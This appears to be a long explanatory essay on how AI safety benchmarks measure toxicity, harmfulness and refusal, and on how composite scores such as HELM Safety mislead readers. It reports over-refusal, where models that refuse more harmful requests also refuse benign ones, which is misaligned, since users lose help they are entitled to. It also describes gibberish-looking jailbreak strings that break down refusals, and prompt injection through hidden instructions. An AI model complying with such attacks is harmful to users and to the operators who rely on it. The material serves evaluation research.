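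The ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks correlated slightly more strongly with capability than with safety benchmarks under other labels, which fits Ren and colleagues' suspicion. But the correlations differed in strength by only 0.04 on average. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models looked less safe. One reason may be that some of these tests count correct answers as a sign of danger. WMDP, filed under unsafe behaviour, does this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 of these questions, and Desai and colleagues marked each refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that withholds an answer it knows gets the same mark as one that doesn't know it.

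Toxicity hardly features in the analysis. Desai and colleagues stopped collecting results for *RealToxicityPrompts* early because it no longer separated the models. They kept one toxicity dataset, Civil Comments, and grouped it under "safety detection" with a content-moderation dataset and a test in which models judge whether text is safe. In Civil Comments, a model answers "True" or "False" to whether each online comment is toxic. The score therefore measures how well a model recognises toxicity in other people's writing, and a model could score well and still insult its users. Only 10.8% of the comments are toxic, so a model that always answered "False" would be right 89.2% of the time.

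The weak agreement within "safety detection" comes from comparing just three benchmarks, which gives only three pairs. None of these benchmarks measures how toxic a model's own replies are, so the result can't settle whether toxicity and harmfulness are correlated.

### The influence of the scorer

Two benchmarks may agree because they measure the same construct or because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues found signs of a shared-method effect in tests of bias. If gender bias and racial bias were stable attributes of a model, two different tests of gender bias should agree better than the gender and race parts of a single test. Instead, correlations between parts of the same test were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between different tests of bias against the same group.

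The researchers then estimated how much a shared label and a shared score format each contributed to the correlation between any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers graded by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the label. When the researchers distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label contributed nothing.

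This doesn't establish that format matters more than content, because the two are hard to separate in these data. LLM judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, so grading by an LLM judge almost coincides with testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also rank models alike, and the simpler comparison counts this as an effect of format because they share a format but not a label. The one refusal benchmark not graded by an LLM judge, a multiple-choice test from a collection called SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of the other refusal tests. This suggests that format matters more, but it is only one benchmark.

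Desai and colleagues had a second LLM judge regrade four of the benchmarks, and all of their main results held. This makes it less likely that the results come from errors specific to one judge, but it doesn't rule out errors that LLM judges share.

### Three factors or three kinds of scorer

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the dimensions behind eight well-known benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 models, of which 134 had the complete results this analysis needed. They estimated a single ability for each model on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of latent factors that would reproduce the correlations between the eight sets of estimates.

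One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Three was the best number of factors by two of the usual criteria. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped and what the researchers named each factor.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests, in the researchers' description | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
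| Refusal strictness | *SORRY-Bench* | Refusing harmful requests | LLM trained as a judge |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | LLM judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | DoNotAnswer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
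| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String match |

The groups in the first column line up with the scorers in the last. LLM judges scored every benchmark in the first group, string matches scored both in the third, and the second group has the two remaining scorers. The groups match the benchmarks' content less well. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet they are spread across all three groups. AdvBench resembles a test about health more than it resembles HarmBench. Scoring both AdvBench and the health test by string match may be part of the reason, since no other reason is obvious.

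Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't rule this out. They repeated the analysis on individual items, which shows that the result doesn't depend on reducing each benchmark to one number, but they used the same pass-or-fail scores from the same scorers. A better check would be to have one judge regrade the responses to all five tests of harmful requests and see whether AdvBench and DoNotAnswer then group with the other three.

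The scorer can't easily explain the truthfulness group. A text-similarity model and a classifier have no clear reason to make the same mistakes, so that group may reflect something real. But the second and third groups each have only two benchmarks, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.58, and a factor that rests on a single moderate correlation is fragile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are suitably cautious, treating "at least two" dimensions as the robust conclusion and describing their factor names as summaries, not validated constructs.

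The evidence is stronger for refusal and over-refusal, because both studies found a negative correlation between benchmarks of the two. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. A high score on OR-Bench-Hard means answering benign requests, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more benign ones. Desai and colleagues found a weaker average correlation of −0.42 across more benchmarks.

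It is less clear whether refusal and over-refusal are two attributes or one. Desai and colleagues found that modelling separate abilities helped more for this pair than for any other pair of labels, raising AUC by 0.062. But a model with one shared ability and no negative discriminations can't represent a single tendency that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. They reversed the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores for this reason before comparing them with capability, but they mention no such step for over-refusal. Factor analysis allows opposite signs, and it put refusal and over-refusal on the same factor. A simple explanation is that models differ in how readily they refuse anything alarming, which refusal tests reward and over-refusal tests penalise.

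Al Hasan and Biswas's finding that over-refusal and harmful compliance are almost unrelated doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Their sample was small, and they counted harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing.

### Dimensions within a single benchmark

Even one benchmark may combine several attributes. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Three of those four (SimpleSafetyTests, the harmful half of XSTest and a set of Anthropic's red-team prompts) did little to distinguish the 81 models in the collection, because the average pass rate on each was between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, left enough variation to study, so any measured differences between these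 models in refusing harmful requests came mostly from HarmBench.

HarmBench has three kinds of request. In this analysis, 199 items were direct requests for something harmful, 99 set the request in a longer context, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared versions of item response theory with one ability for all 398 items, one for each kind of request, and one for each of seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment. They hid a fifth of the responses and measured how well each version predicted them by log-loss, where lower is better:

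log-loss = −(1/n) · Σ log(probability given to what actually happened)

The table's last column converts the log-loss into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each version assigned to the actual result.

| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72.5% |
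| Three abilities, by kind of request | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven abilities, by subject | 0.255 | 77.5% |

One ability was not enough, because the three-ability version beat the best single-ability version in all five random splits of the data. Going from three to seven abilities added almost nothing.

Much of the separation comes from copyright. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that can't reproduce a song's lyrics will pass even if it doesn't refuse the request.

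They therefore removed the copyright items and tried again. Separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, meaning that the typical probability given to the actual result rose from 74.6% to 75.7%. The single-ability version here also lacked the minimum chance of passing, which had greatly improved its predictions on the full set, and adding it might close the gap. The results strongly support treating copyright separately but give much weaker support for splitting the rest of HarmBench.

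A single score can also make developers look more different than they are. Stewart and colleagues matched models from OpenAI and Anthropic on overall refusal ability and looked for items that one company's models still passed more often. They found 13, but only one remained when they matched the models within each kind of request. This suggests that the companies' models had different mixes of strengths, which a single ability score couldn't represent. However, matching within narrower groups can also hide real differences, and the comparison was small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

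These findings apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety scores it. Two LLM judges grade each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the top score. A different scorer or a more lenient pass mark could change the pattern.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single dimension. They tested models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. The largest dimension in the responses accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next, above the ratio of 3 that they required before treating a test as one-dimensional. On another multilingual set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. This is supported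 by research which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal, although later work found weaker secondary directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 "model configurations", but these come from only 16 models, most of which they ran at several settings of randomness. xAI's Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to up to 28.1% of requests, while no other family went above 11.8%. This gap could account for part of the dominant dimension. All the items were harmful requests, and one LLM judge graded the replies, so the result concerns refusal rather than safety in general.

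Zhang and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues also define "one thing" differently. Zhang and colleagues require one dimension to be much larger than the others, while Stewart and colleagues require that no further dimension improve the predictions. A benchmark can meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, so they share about 62% of their variance. That is enough for a rough ranking of models, but someone who needs a model to resist requests hidden in long documents should still look at the contextual items separately.

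### Safety tests for agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. Its three main benchmarks test different behaviours. R-Judge tests how well a model can tell from records of other agents' actions whether they acted safely. InjecAgent measures whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

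The three ranked the same 18 models differently. The table gives four of them, with higher scores meaning safer.

| Model | R-Judge, share of safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first on AgentHarm and last on this R-Judge measure. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have ranked first by failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them.

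R-Judge's headline score has a different flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 52.7%. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.690

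This empty strategy scores higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the empty strategy 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

The choice of metric also changes how closely R-Judge appears to track general capability. Its F1 score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records recognised correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. Both correlations are based on the same verdicts by the same models, so researchers who chose different metrics could disagree about whether R-Judge mostly tracks capability.

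Small samples can mislead too. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. They declined to name any latent factor from so few models, which seems reasonable.

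One pair of tests did agree. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test that used StrongREJECT's questions. With a sample of 19 models, the uncertainty is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm when the model acts as an agent and the jailbreak test in conversation. The correlation is therefore some evidence that harmful compliance is a real attribute that carries over between settings, but it isn't evidence that the same attribute covers resisting hidden instructions or recognising danger.

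### Why a correlation can't settle it

As Cronbach and Meehl warned, a weak correlation doesn't show whether a test or the concept is flawed. Safety tests may also correlate weakly because nearly every model passes one of them, which leaves little variation to compare, or because the concept has several distinct parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that needn't correlate with one another. Heart rate belongs in the score even if it doesn't predict skin colour. A safety score could be legitimate in the same way, but factor analysis wouldn't be the right test of it, so its makers would have to justify their choice of parts and weights on other grounds.

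Two constructs can be strongly correlated and still be distinct. Suppose ten developers train their models against both slurs and bomb recipes, some thoroughly and some carelessly. Toxicity and harmfulness scores might then correlate at 0.9 across the ten models, because each developer was about equally thorough on both. If an eleventh developer installs only a profanity filter, its model will score very well on toxicity and still explain how to build a bomb. Anyone who had dropped the harmfulness test as redundant would miss the problem.

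A correlation between toxicity and harmfulness scores across models does not show that the same replies are toxic and harmful. A careless developer's model might insult people in one conversation and politely explain how to build a bomb in another. It would score badly on both measures, although no single reply was both toxic and harmful.

None of the five benchmark studies from 2026 described here compares toxic output, harmful replies and risk in use across the same models. Desai and colleagues came closest to comparing the first two, but their test of toxic output was unusable because it no longer separated the models. None of the studies measures risk in use, since that would require records of who used each system and what happened to them. The statistical case against treating safety benchmarks as interchangeable therefore comes mainly from differences within harmfulness and related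 properties, such as refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness. The studies also don't show how closely toxicity follows harmfulness among current models, or whether either predicts injuries or losses.

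## How does a single safety score mislead its readers?

Many people who rely on a safety score never look at the tests behind it. A company choosing a model may see only a leaderboard with one number per model, and it can pick the wrong model even when the numbers are correct. Desai and colleagues point out that such summaries influence which models people adopt.

### Two models with the same average

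In a hypothetical example, a tester gives two models a toxicity test, a refusal test and an agent test, then averages each model's three results.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are not toxic | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Share of harmful requests refused | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Share of agent tasks without a hazardous action | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Models A and B suit different uses, but their average scores are equal, so buyers who looked only at the average would think the choice made no difference. A forum host who wants a model to write posts should choose Model A, because 1% of its texts are toxic, compared with 10% of Model B's. A company with a public chatbot faces more risk from users who want help with crimes, so it should choose Model B, which fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for Model A. An agent operator should choose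 Model A, which takes a hazardous action in 15% of tasks, compared with 21% for Model B, although neither is safe enough to use unsupervised on a customer database.

The tie depends on the weights. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the three tests, in the order of the table, and add up to 1, then

A's score − B's score = 0.09w₁ − 0.15w₂ + 0.06w₃

With equal weights, the two models score the same. If the toxicity test gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, Model A leads by 0.908 to 0.885. If the refusal test gets half instead, Model B leads by 0.898 to 0.860. Equal weights are no more neutral than these, because choosing them means counting a percentage point of rude text the same as a percentage point of hazardous actions.

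Real models can differ in this way too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes an evaluation of 11 older models in which GPT-4 led on accuracy and robustness, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxicity, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxicity. The survey interprets Llama's score as a sign that it was the most likely to refuse toxic prompts. If so, even the toxicity component partly measured refusal.

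### How HELM Safety forms its average

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a widely used leaderboard from Stanford, combines five datasets into one score to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. For BBQ, the bias benchmark, the score is the share of correct answers. For the other four (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and Anthropic's red-team prompts), two LLM judges grade each reply, and the score is the average of their grades. The overall score is the mean of all five results, each put on a scale from 0 to 1.

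Each dataset counts for a fifth of the total, whatever its size. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and HarmBench has 400, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt has four times the weight of one HarmBench prompt. Yet SimpleSafetyTests is meant to be easy, with short requests that almost anyone would recognise as harmful.

Nearly all recent models do well on four of the five parts. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), a data sheet from a nonprofit that grades AI companies, lists the component scores of six models as of November 2025. The table compares their HarmBench scores with their averages on the other four parts.

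| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | HELM Safety mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The near-perfect components raise every model's overall score. Grok-4 gets a respectable 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, and it would have scored 0.76 even with a zero there. Because models differ little on the near-perfect components, HarmBench accounts for most of the ranking. GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 0.14 overall, and about four fifths of that gap comes from HarmBench. The ranking therefore mostly reflects one kind of evidence, though a reader may think it reflects five, and HarmBench mixes several kinds of refusal.

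The name "HarmBench" can also mislead. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry for the dataset, the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses its own classifier to judge the replies. HELM sends the same requests directly to the model and uses different judges. GPT-5's score of 0.98 is therefore not evidence that it would withstand the original attacks.

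Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 have mean HELM Safety scores between 0.90 and 0.98. It suggests that leading models are converging on a "safety ceiling" where the benchmarks may be too coarse to tell them apart. This ceiling is better explained as a limit of the benchmarks than as a limit on how safe models can be, so a model that reaches it may still have plenty of room to become safer.

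The same models look very different on another Stanford leaderboard, HELM AIR, which takes its prompts from risks named in government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute's companion data sheet, *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), reports a mean of 0.40 for Grok-4, less than half its HELM Safety mean, and 0.48 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average, by 0.93 to 0.90, but trails it on content safety, by 0.83 to 0.88. The two would tie if content safety counted three times as much as each of the other three categories, and Claude would lead if content safety counted any more than that.

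Other composites combine qualities that have even less in common. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* calls Claude Opus 4.5 the "safest frontier model" at the time, based on its average across six tests. One checks whether a model refuses to answer biology questions that could help someone make a weapon, another how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions, and a third how often it does harm in text adventure games. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents preliminary results for a "Safe AI Certificate" that covers human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful actions. Its top model gets an A with 81 points, the average of component scores of 74, 100 and 68. The next four models also score 100 on the second component, so it raises all five totals without helping anyone choose between the models. All these qualities may be worth having,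 but a buyer who knows only that a model came first for "safety" can't tell which of them it has.

Composite scores also feed into other composites. HELM Safety is one of the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Expert reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and give each company a letter grade in each domain they cover, such as "current harms" or governance. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Nobody could infer from a company's overall grade that its model did poorly on HarmBench. The institute does publish the evidence, and it warns readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", because benchmarks miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis and wrongful deaths.

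### From civil to harmless, and from refusing to safe

Readers can draw unsupported conclusions even from a score for a single construct. For example, they may conclude that a model is harmless because it writes civil text. In an example Kaiyom and colleagues give from SimpleSafetyTests, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both complied with a request for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money, with a caveat that this might be unethical. Both models refused every other request in the set. Such an email has to be friendly to work, so it would contain nothing that a toxicity classifier is designed to flag. A better-written email would look even less toxic and do more damage.

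A model that refuses harmful requests is also not necessarily safe. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench twice, once with the plain requests and once with an automatically generated string added to each request to break down the model's refusals. The strings look like gibberish to a person, but adding them lowered scores by an average of 25.9% and changed the order of the models.

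| Model | Plain requests | With attack strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |

On plain requests, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo ranked second and third of the nine models. Under attack, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B ranked above both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first both times. A company choosing between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on the plain scores would have picked Claude 3 Haiku, which did worse under attack. These models are old, and a newer one may resist this attack, but people keep inventing new ones.

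A model that resisted every attack could still be unsafe. The patient who asks the pharmacy's chatbot about two more tablets isn't making a harmful request, so a refusal test doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Kaiyom and colleagues write that their own leaderboard cannot designate any model as safe, because its tests don't cover every risk or examine any one risk in depth. They expect even the best-performing models to behave unsafely at times.

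### From a pass rate to a probability of harm

A model's 5% failure rate on a safety test applies only to the prompts that the test's makers chose, so it is not the model's chance of causing harm. How often anyone is harmed depends on how common such requests are in real use and on what happens after the model answers.

Yu and colleagues found that few benchmarks help readers bridge this gap. Of the 210 they reviewed, 81% test only known risks, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on a binary result, such as pass or fail. Of the 36 that grade severity, 14 justify the levels by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The rest rely on their makers' judgment or an LLM's, or give no reason. Even scores on a five-point scale are hard to average if nobody has established that going from 4 to 5 adds as much harm as going from 1 to 2. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and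 ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

They recommend the term "observed frequency" for what a benchmark measures, and they make that figure more informative by adjusting for how common each kind of request is: (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence. Their example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark behind HELM AIR, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For self-harm, the result is 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about one message in 91,000. For hate and toxicity, it is 0.049 × 0.0014 = 0.000069, or about one in 14,600. The two refusal rates, 97.8% and 95.1%, look almost the same, but across all messages the model would answer hateful requests about six times as often as requests about self-harm.

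Two other rows need a correction. The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, so the printed results can be reproduced only by swapping the two prevalences as well. The appendix has the right pairing. Sexual content has a refusal rate of 80.6% and an expected frequency of one message in 87, not the one in 111 that follows from the main table's inputs. The corrected figures follow.

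| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Answered about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 91,000 messages |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 14,600 messages |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 830 messages |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 87 messages |

The unweighted average of the four refusal rates is 89.6%. Weighting each rate by how often people make that kind of request lowers the average to 81.5%, because most of these requests are for sexual content, which the model refuses least.

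Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a single category, where the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not for a total across categories. In their appendix, Claude 3 Opus has a higher average refusal rate over the four categories than Llama 3 8B (85.1% against 82.9%) but refuses fewer requests for sexual content (68.8% against 80.2%). Adding up the expected frequencies reverses their order, since Claude 3 Opus would answer a request in one of the four categories about once in 50 messages, and Llama 3 8B about once in 73.

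The total does not establish that Llama 3 8B is the safer of the two, because the formula leaves out severity, which engineers count as part of risk along with likelihood. Sexual content dominates the total only because people ask for it so often, and much of it may be fiction for adults. A single answer that encourages a suicidal person could do more harm than thousands of erotic stories.

A single safety score also doesn't measure whether an answer leads to harm. Someone who receives instructions for a weapon may never try to build it, and a reply to a message about self-harm may be kind and useful, which would make it better than a refusal. The WildChat dataset is also biased, since its users aren't a random sample of the public.

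Yu and colleagues sketch a fuller calculation for copyright, where harm has a price. On HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright requests that came with known jailbreak prompts. They assume that 1% of queries are of this kind, that 0.2% of failures lead to a lawsuit or payment, and that a medium-sized platform handles 3.65 million queries a year. A typical award of damages is $31,591. Then

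expected cost = 0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

(They round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000.) On these assumptions, a costly failure happens about once in eight million queries, even though the failure rate on the benchmark is one in 170. The estimate is extremely rough. The 1% is the share of messages with jailbreak prompts on any subject, which probably makes the result too high. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which makes the result too low because it gives the largest awards less weight than an expected cost should. Still, a company's lawyers could replace each guess with a better one, which they couldn't do with a refusal rate of 99.4%.

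### From a model's score to a product's safety

A model's score is only part of the evidence about a product built on it. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers who bring up mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each had 12.5% of replies rated below "good". But the researchers estimate that ChatGPT accounts for 59% of teenagers' use and Claude for 3%, which gives about 46,200 such conversations a month with ChatGPT and 2,300 with Claude. After weighting for severity and for how far the replies fell short, they put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model.

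Nobody observed these harms; the estimate rests on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product, and on an LLM judge that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. The 14-fold difference matters to someone responsible for total harm, such as a health ministry deciding which company to speak to first. It doesn't mean that a teenager would be better off switching to Claude, because the failure rate per conversation is the same.

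Products also differ from the models inside them because companies add filters. AILuminate, a benchmark that grades systems from "poor" to "excellent" on 12 kinds of hazard, tests some systems with external filters and others without. Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two groups directly. A developer who downloads a model and runs it without a filter can't rely on a grade given to the model with one. A grade for ordinary use also doesn't apply to hostile use. When testers tried to jailbreak the systems, nearly every score fell, some by a full grade or more.

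### When one number is justified

The best argument for a composite safety score is that some useful scores combine unlike things on purpose. The five signs in the Apgar score for newborns needn't share one underlying attribute, but their total is more useful to a midwife with little time than five separate charts. On this view, the finding that safety benchmarks don't share a single dimension is no objection to a composite, because a composite doesn't require them to.

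People who release models also need a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to decide whether a gain in refusals makes up for a loss in politeness. Publishing a formula for that trade-off is arguably more honest than settling it in a private meeting. Stewart and colleagues criticize HELM Safety's average, but they accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes.

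The defence has some merit, but the Apgar score, unlike most safety scores, serves one decision, whether a newborn needs help right away. A low mark on any sign leads to the same first step of attending to the baby. In a safety score, by contrast, a poor toxicity result calls for more training to avoid toxic language, while a poor agent result may call for removing the agent's access to a database. A developer who sees only the total can't tell which of these changes is needed.

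The parts of the Apgar score also tend to fail together in the worst emergencies. A baby whose heart has stopped won't be breathing well and moving vigorously, so good marks on the other signs can't hide the problem. The parts of a safety score aren't linked in this way, as Grok-4's results on HELM Safety show. Finally, doctors have compared Apgar totals with the babies' later outcomes, but Yu and colleagues found few safety benchmarks whose makers had tried to compare the scores with an outside measure.

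A composite safety score is therefore legitimate if its makers name the decision it serves, choose the parts and weights for that decision, prevent high scores on some parts from hiding a dangerous result on another, and check the total against outcomes. A company that runs one chatbot for one group of users could meet these conditions and use the total to compare successive versions. The makers of a public leaderboard would struggle to meet even the first condition, because its readers include the forum host, the chatbot company and the agent operator, who make different decisions.

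The need for a yes-or-no answer is a weaker argument than it looks, because an average isn't the only way to get one. A company can set a minimum for each part and release a model only if it clears them all:

release if toxicity result ≥ 0.95 and refusal result ≥ 0.90 and agent result ≥ 0.80

Under these invented minimums, neither of the two models with an average of 0.88 would pass. Model A fails on refusal, and Model B fails on toxicity and, narrowly, on agent tasks. The company gets its single answer and also learns what to fix. But a model that narrowly misses one minimum fails no matter how well it does on the rest, and someone still has to justify the numbers, since 0.80 would be far too low for an agent with access to customer records.

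### Reporting the parts

A tester could prevent much of the confusion by adding a few lines of text. The table shows how a full report of Model A's refusal result might look. Both the model and the added details are invented.

| What to state | Entry for Model A |
|---|---|
| Construct | Harmfulness, measured by refusal of harmful requests |
| Unit judged | One reply to one typed request, graded by an LLM judge |
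| Result | 800 of 1,000 requests refused (95% interval: 77.5% to 82.5%) |
| Severity | Of the other 200 replies, 150 gave no useful help, 45 helped with minor offences and 5 helped with something that could kill |
| Context of use | Public chatbot in English, tested without the product's filter |
| Other components | Toxicity and agent results listed separately |

The line for the unit judged is the most useful for distinguishing the three terms. If the unit is a single reply, the result can support a statement about toxicity or harmfulness, but a statement about safety needs further evidence about users, filters and consequences. The severity line alone can change a decision. A company might hold back a model because of the five replies that could lead to someone's death, even if it would accept the 45 that help people dodge a parking fine.

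Yu and colleagues propose a checklist in which benchmark makers define each harm they measure, state whose values decided what counts as harmful, list the risks they left out, and say whether they tested the model alone or the whole system. They rate this last step as low effort. Measuring how common each kind of request is takes much more work, and small research groups may not manage it. They could still report an observed rate without calling it a probability.

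Some developers already report safety results by category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections for disallowed content, jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also separates conversations about mental health from a general test of health advice. A hospital and a company that builds agents could each look up the results relevant to them, which they could not do with a single safety score.

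Better reports help only if people read them, and benchmark developers often don't know who does. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or industry. The developers hoped that others would use their work to compare models, track progress and hold companies to account, but they were unsure whether anyone used it in these ways or at all. Those in industry didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests that drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep adapting as the product changed.

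One of the five saw no clear consequence of a good or bad result, except that it lets a company say its product is okay, and thought that corporations often publish safety benchmarks for publicity. Another worried that the scores give developers "a false sense" of safety. A third, who worked on mental health, described how hard it was to get even clinical psychiatrists to agree on what counts as harm. Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, can't represent the field, and those disappointed with benchmarks may have been more eager to talk.

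Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed companies would soon train on any prompt he published, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. Another, who worked on bias and toxicity, had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether model developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but saw little reason to without that feedback.
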